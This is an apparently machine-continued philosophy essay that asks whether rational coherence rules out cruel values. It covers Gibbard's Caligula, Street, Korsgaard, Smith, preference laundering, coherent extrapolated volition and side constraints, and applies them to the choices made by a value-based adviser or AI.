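Most defenders of reflective equilibrium refuse to filter out unjustified judgements at the start, because such a filter would need moral criteria before anyone had examined the moral arguments. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, adds that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, which leaves little choice but to appeal to some kind of human judgement. If he is right, the procedure will depend on the people who use it, however much we improve it.

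### Caligula without contradictions

In 1999 the philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty, who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs, makes no errors of reasoning, and has values that all fit together, which is more than the axioms require.

Philosophers who follow Kant generally deny that someone who values torturing people could be fully rational, because they think coherence itself rules out such values. Those who follow Hume say that such a person could be fully rational, and would then have reason to torture people. Moral realists, who think that moral truths don't depend on what anybody values, say that such a person could exist but would be wrong.

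Sharon Street takes Hume's side. She is a constructivist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes constructivism as the view that truths about what people should do depend on what rational agents would accept under certain conditions. Street thinks these truths also depend on the values each person starts with, so she accepts that Caligula, who starts by valuing suffering, has reason to cause it.

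She finds this less alarming than her critics do, because such a being would be very unlike us. Cruel people usually also want friends, admiration or a clear conscience, and those wishes give them reasons to stop. This is probably true of most cruel people, but someone can do great harm without being an ideally coherent Caligula. Victor, for example, may love his own children and wish hunger only on other people's. Even if nearly everybody has some decent values, an adviser who counts on this is relying on human psychology rather than coherence.

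Street also compares moral commitments to love, which depends on accidents of a person's life but still grips people. Michael Bratman replies that love's power to move someone is different from its authority over what she should do. The comparison also applies equally to Caligula, whose commitment to cruelty may grip him just as strongly.

Realists escape Street's conclusion, but she thinks they face a worse problem. If moral truth is independent of what people value, any of countless coherent systems of value might have been the true one, including Caligula's and that of a man who lives to count blades of grass. Finding the true one would then be like winning a lottery, so people should expect to have lost. *Moral Lottery* (2011) replies that we assign equal odds in a lottery because we know how it works, and nothing similar requires us to give equal odds to every system of value. A realist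 can therefore be confident that Caligula is mistaken. But since his values are coherent, that confidence has to come from the realist's own belief that cruelty is bad.

Some philosophers who share Street's Humean approach have tried to avoid her conclusion by bringing in other people. James Lenman would exclude torture for fun because it couldn't survive deliberation within a community, and he regards Caligula's case as a political failure rather than a failure of reflection. Dale Dorsey considers the immoralist socially dysfunctional, and relies on agreement among people whose sentiments are in "a sound state". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Dorsey presupposes the common core of human values that he is supposed to construct. Lenman's view has a similar difficulty, since a community of people like Caligula could deliberate and still accept torture for fun.

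In later work, Street herself looked for a problem that every agent faces and that ethics solves best. She proposed loss, since anyone who is attached to things can lose them. Drawing on Buddhism, she suggests that people can escape this problem by identifying with a point of view that belongs to nobody in particular, from which they would feel compassion for everyone. The argument applies to Caligula because he can lose what he loves, but he might prefer to keep his attachments and bear the losses, as many kind people do.

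### Does valuing anything mean valuing people?

Christine Korsgaard, whose work Gibbard was reviewing when he introduced Caligula, thinks that Caligula does contradict himself. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. When someone reflects on a goal and decides to pursue it, she treats it as worth pursuing.
2. Goals are worth pursuing only because beings who can reflect and choose confer value on them.
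3. She must therefore value her own capacity to reflect and choose, which Korsgaard, following Kant, calls her humanity.
4. Other people have the same capacity, so she must value theirs as well.

On Korsgaard's view, a Mafioso may value his loyalty to the family, but he can't justify his conduct by principles that everyone could adopt. His life lacks the unity that she thinks a person needs to be fully an agent.

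Critics doubt the third step, because a condition of something's value need not be valuable itself. Medicine is valuable only because people get ill, but that doesn't make illness valuable. Korsgaard answers that following some principles is part of what it is to be an agent, just as being able to shelter people is part of what it is to be a house. A building that can't shelter anyone is no house at all, rather than a bad one, and someone who rejects these principles likewise fails to be an agent. David Enoch has replied that Caligula could be content to be something very like an agent, as long as he can carry out his plans.

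The fourth step is no easier. Caligula may value his own capacity to choose because it is his, just as a father may value his daughter because she is his without valuing all daughters equally. Korsgaard holds that reasons are essentially public, so Caligula can't treat his humanity as a reason for others to respect him while denying that theirs is a reason for him to respect them. But he may not think that others have any reason to respect him, and may simply rely on guards to protect him.

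Onora O'Neill, another Kantian, tries to do without the claim about value. She starts from the fact that people have to live and reason together, and argues that a group can't coherently adopt a principle that would destroy the agency of some of its members. This gives groups a reason to prohibit violence, coercion and deception. But Caligula can live as he does without proposing that everybody else should too.

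Even if one of these arguments succeeds, the kind of incoherence it establishes doesn't violate the axioms. A Mafioso can have complete and transitive preferences, satisfy independence and continuity, and never lose money to a money pump. A researcher who accepted Korsgaard's conclusion would have to add respect for persons as a requirement.

### Would rational people agree?

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that what a person has reason to do depends on what she would want if she were fully rational, and that fully rational people would come to want the same things. He thought that being rational includes looking for general desires that explain and unify particular ones. If Anna wants her niece, her neighbour and a stranger each to have enough to eat, she may come to want this for everyone.

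By the same procedure, if Victor wants each of three families to go hungry, he can unify his desires by wanting everybody to go hungry. Both people's desires are then more unified, but the two people disagree about more than before.

Smith accepted that convergence isn't guaranteed, but as evidence for it he pointed to disagreements that moral argument has helped resolve, such as the one over slavery. This is some evidence that human beings converge, though wars and laws also changed what people were willing to defend. It is much weaker evidence that Caligula would, because the people who came to agree already had a lot in common.

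*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a forum post, questions the thesis that a machine with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. It uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain, except for pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. According to the post, a fully rational agent would drop such an arbitrary preference.

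That may be right about Tuesdays, but Victor can be cruel without arbitrary exceptions. He can want everyone, including himself, to suffer as much as possible every day of the week. Requiring impartiality wouldn't exclude him either, because someone who minimizes total welfare weighs everyone's welfare equally, just as someone who maximizes it does. We can call his preference for suffering over happiness arbitrary only if we already think happiness is better.

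### Leaving out the malice

If coherence doesn't exclude harmful values, something else has to. One remedy changes the preferences before anyone adds them up. Suppose an act costs a victim 10 units of utility and pleases three malicious onlookers by 4 units each, on a scale that allows comparisons between people. The total is

4 + 4 + 4 − 10 = 2

so a method that maximizes total utility recommends the act. With only two onlookers the total would be −2, and with a stadium full of them almost any cruelty would pass. If the method ignores the onlookers' malicious pleasure, the total is −10 however many of them there are.

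Harsanyi defended excluding preferences based on sadism, envy and resentment by arguing that morality rests on goodwill towards other people. He argued that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another out of malice. In a 1986 essay, Robert Goodin called this practice "laundering preferences" and argued that it need not be disrespectful, because people often have preferences they wish they didn't have.

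Laundering preferences relies on a moral judgement that pleasure in someone's suffering doesn't count, although the suffering does. This judgement comes from outside the theory, since no axiom supports treating the two differently. Whoever launders the preferences also has to know why people want what they want, and choices often don't show it. Two people may pay the same price to watch a boxing match, one for the skill and the other for the injuries. A woman who is glad to see a fraudster go to prison may be vindictive or care about justice. An employee who resents a colleague's higher pay may be envious or may have noticed that they do the same job.

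Laundering also doesn't address harm done without malice. If the three onlookers are thieves who each gain 4 by taking the victim's savings, they may wish him no harm. The total is still 2, and in that case laundering doesn't change it because there is no malice to remove.

Removing harmful values from a function that is supposed to represent one person can also make it less faithful to that person. Without the spite, spiteful Martin's function gives the stranger's money a weight of 0 instead of −0.5, which makes him merely selfish. In Harsanyi's calculation, with utility equal to money, the observer would then have him give away all $40 in the round where gifts double, since the stranger gains two dollars for each one he loses. That is better than recommending that he keep everything, but the new function no longer predicts what Martin will do, and he may not endorse it. Laundering the function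 of a man like Victor may remove most of his values.

### Asking what people would want if they knew more

A researcher can try to work out which harmful preferences would survive better thinking, instead of deleting them. Brandt, who distrusted initial judgements, proposed "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly considers the relevant facts, and the desires that survive count as rational. If Victor hates the families because of a story his uncle told him, learning the truth about them might gradually end his hatred.

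Brandt wanted this procedure to contain no value judgements, so that nobody could accuse the therapist of slipping in an answer. But without them, it can't be relied on to stop Caligula. He enjoys vivid information about his victims' pain, so the therapy might make him crueller. Excluding that result would mean judging that desires strengthened by this kind of knowledge are bad, which would put a value judgement into the procedure.

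In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea from one person to all of humanity. He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up closer together. "Coherent" here means agreement between people, not consistency with the axioms. The AI would act where the extrapolated wishes converged and hold back where they conflicted, and Yudkowsky thought that blocking an action should take less agreement than approving it.

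This gives potential victims some protection, because they would presumably object to whatever Victor had planned for them. That protection depends on whose wishes the machine extrapolates. If it leaves out animals, they have to rely on people's sympathy. Giving a minority's objections extra weight is also a moral decision, and a sensible one if unwanted interference is usually worse than inaction.

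The description of the extrapolation also contains moral judgements. "More the people we wished we were" sounds harmless for Anna, who wishes she were more generous, but Victor may wish he were less squeamish. Growing up together could make people kinder or more conformist, and whoever builds the machine has to decide which of these changes count as progress.

*Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* raises a more basic worry about defining the right values as whatever a person would accept on reflection. An ordinary inquiry can reach a wrong answer because the facts don't depend on what it concludes. But if the endpoint of reflection is correct by definition, reflection could lead someone to value maximizing the number of bricks, and that value would be correct. People who recoil from this result are using their present values to judge where reflection should go. That seems reasonable,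 but it makes their present values a check on the idealized ones.

There may not be a single endpoint to check. Rawls acknowledged that one person might reach different equilibria depending on the course her reflection took. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and wording of moral questions influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and neither expertise nor reflection reduced the effect. If an idealized Victor would become kind after hearing one argument first but stay cruel after hearing another first, someone has to choose which version of him the adviser serves.

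### Forbidding the act whatever the function says

The last remedy leaves the preferences alone and restricts what anyone may do about them. An adviser first removes the forbidden acts from the list, then uses the function to rank the rest. Suppose that nobody may injure or rob a person without that person's consent. Here is how the remedies handle the two cases in which the total came to 2:

| Remedy | Three malicious onlookers | Three thieves |
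|---|---|---|
| None | Allows the act | Allows the act |
| Ignore malice | Stops it | Allows it |
| Idealize the preferences | Depends on what they would still enjoy | Depends on what they would still want |
| Forbid injury and robbery | Stops it | Stops it |

Limits work even when the adviser has misread someone's values or can't tell spite from selfishness. They also fit Korsgaard's argument better than utilities do. She wants people to respect each other's humanity, which is more like a rule about how to treat someone than a quantity to maximize.

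But a limit doesn't make the function itself any less harmful. If Victor can't poison the food or steal it, his function will rank the most harmful remaining act highest, such as persuading the donors to support the opera. A rule against that would also silence colleagues who sincerely prefer opera. Setting limits therefore requires a judgement about which harms people have a right to be protected from and which they must put up with. It also requires other judgements, such as whether someone may break a rule to prevent five other people from breaking it.

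A very low utility can't fully replace such a limit. If poisoning someone has a utility of −1,000, a 1% risk of it lowers expected utility by 10, and any benefit above 10 outweighs the risk. An absolute ban would rule out even the smallest chance of poisoning, whatever the benefit, so the food bank would have to close because any meal might poison someone. Such a ban also violates continuity, so no expected-utility function can represent it.

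The food bank could instead forbid any act with more than a 1% risk of poisoning someone. Two deliveries with a 0.6% risk each would be acceptable separately, but together they carry a risk of almost 1.2%. Somebody has to decide whether to count them as one act or two, and to justify a 1% limit when the people eating the food might have chosen a lower one.
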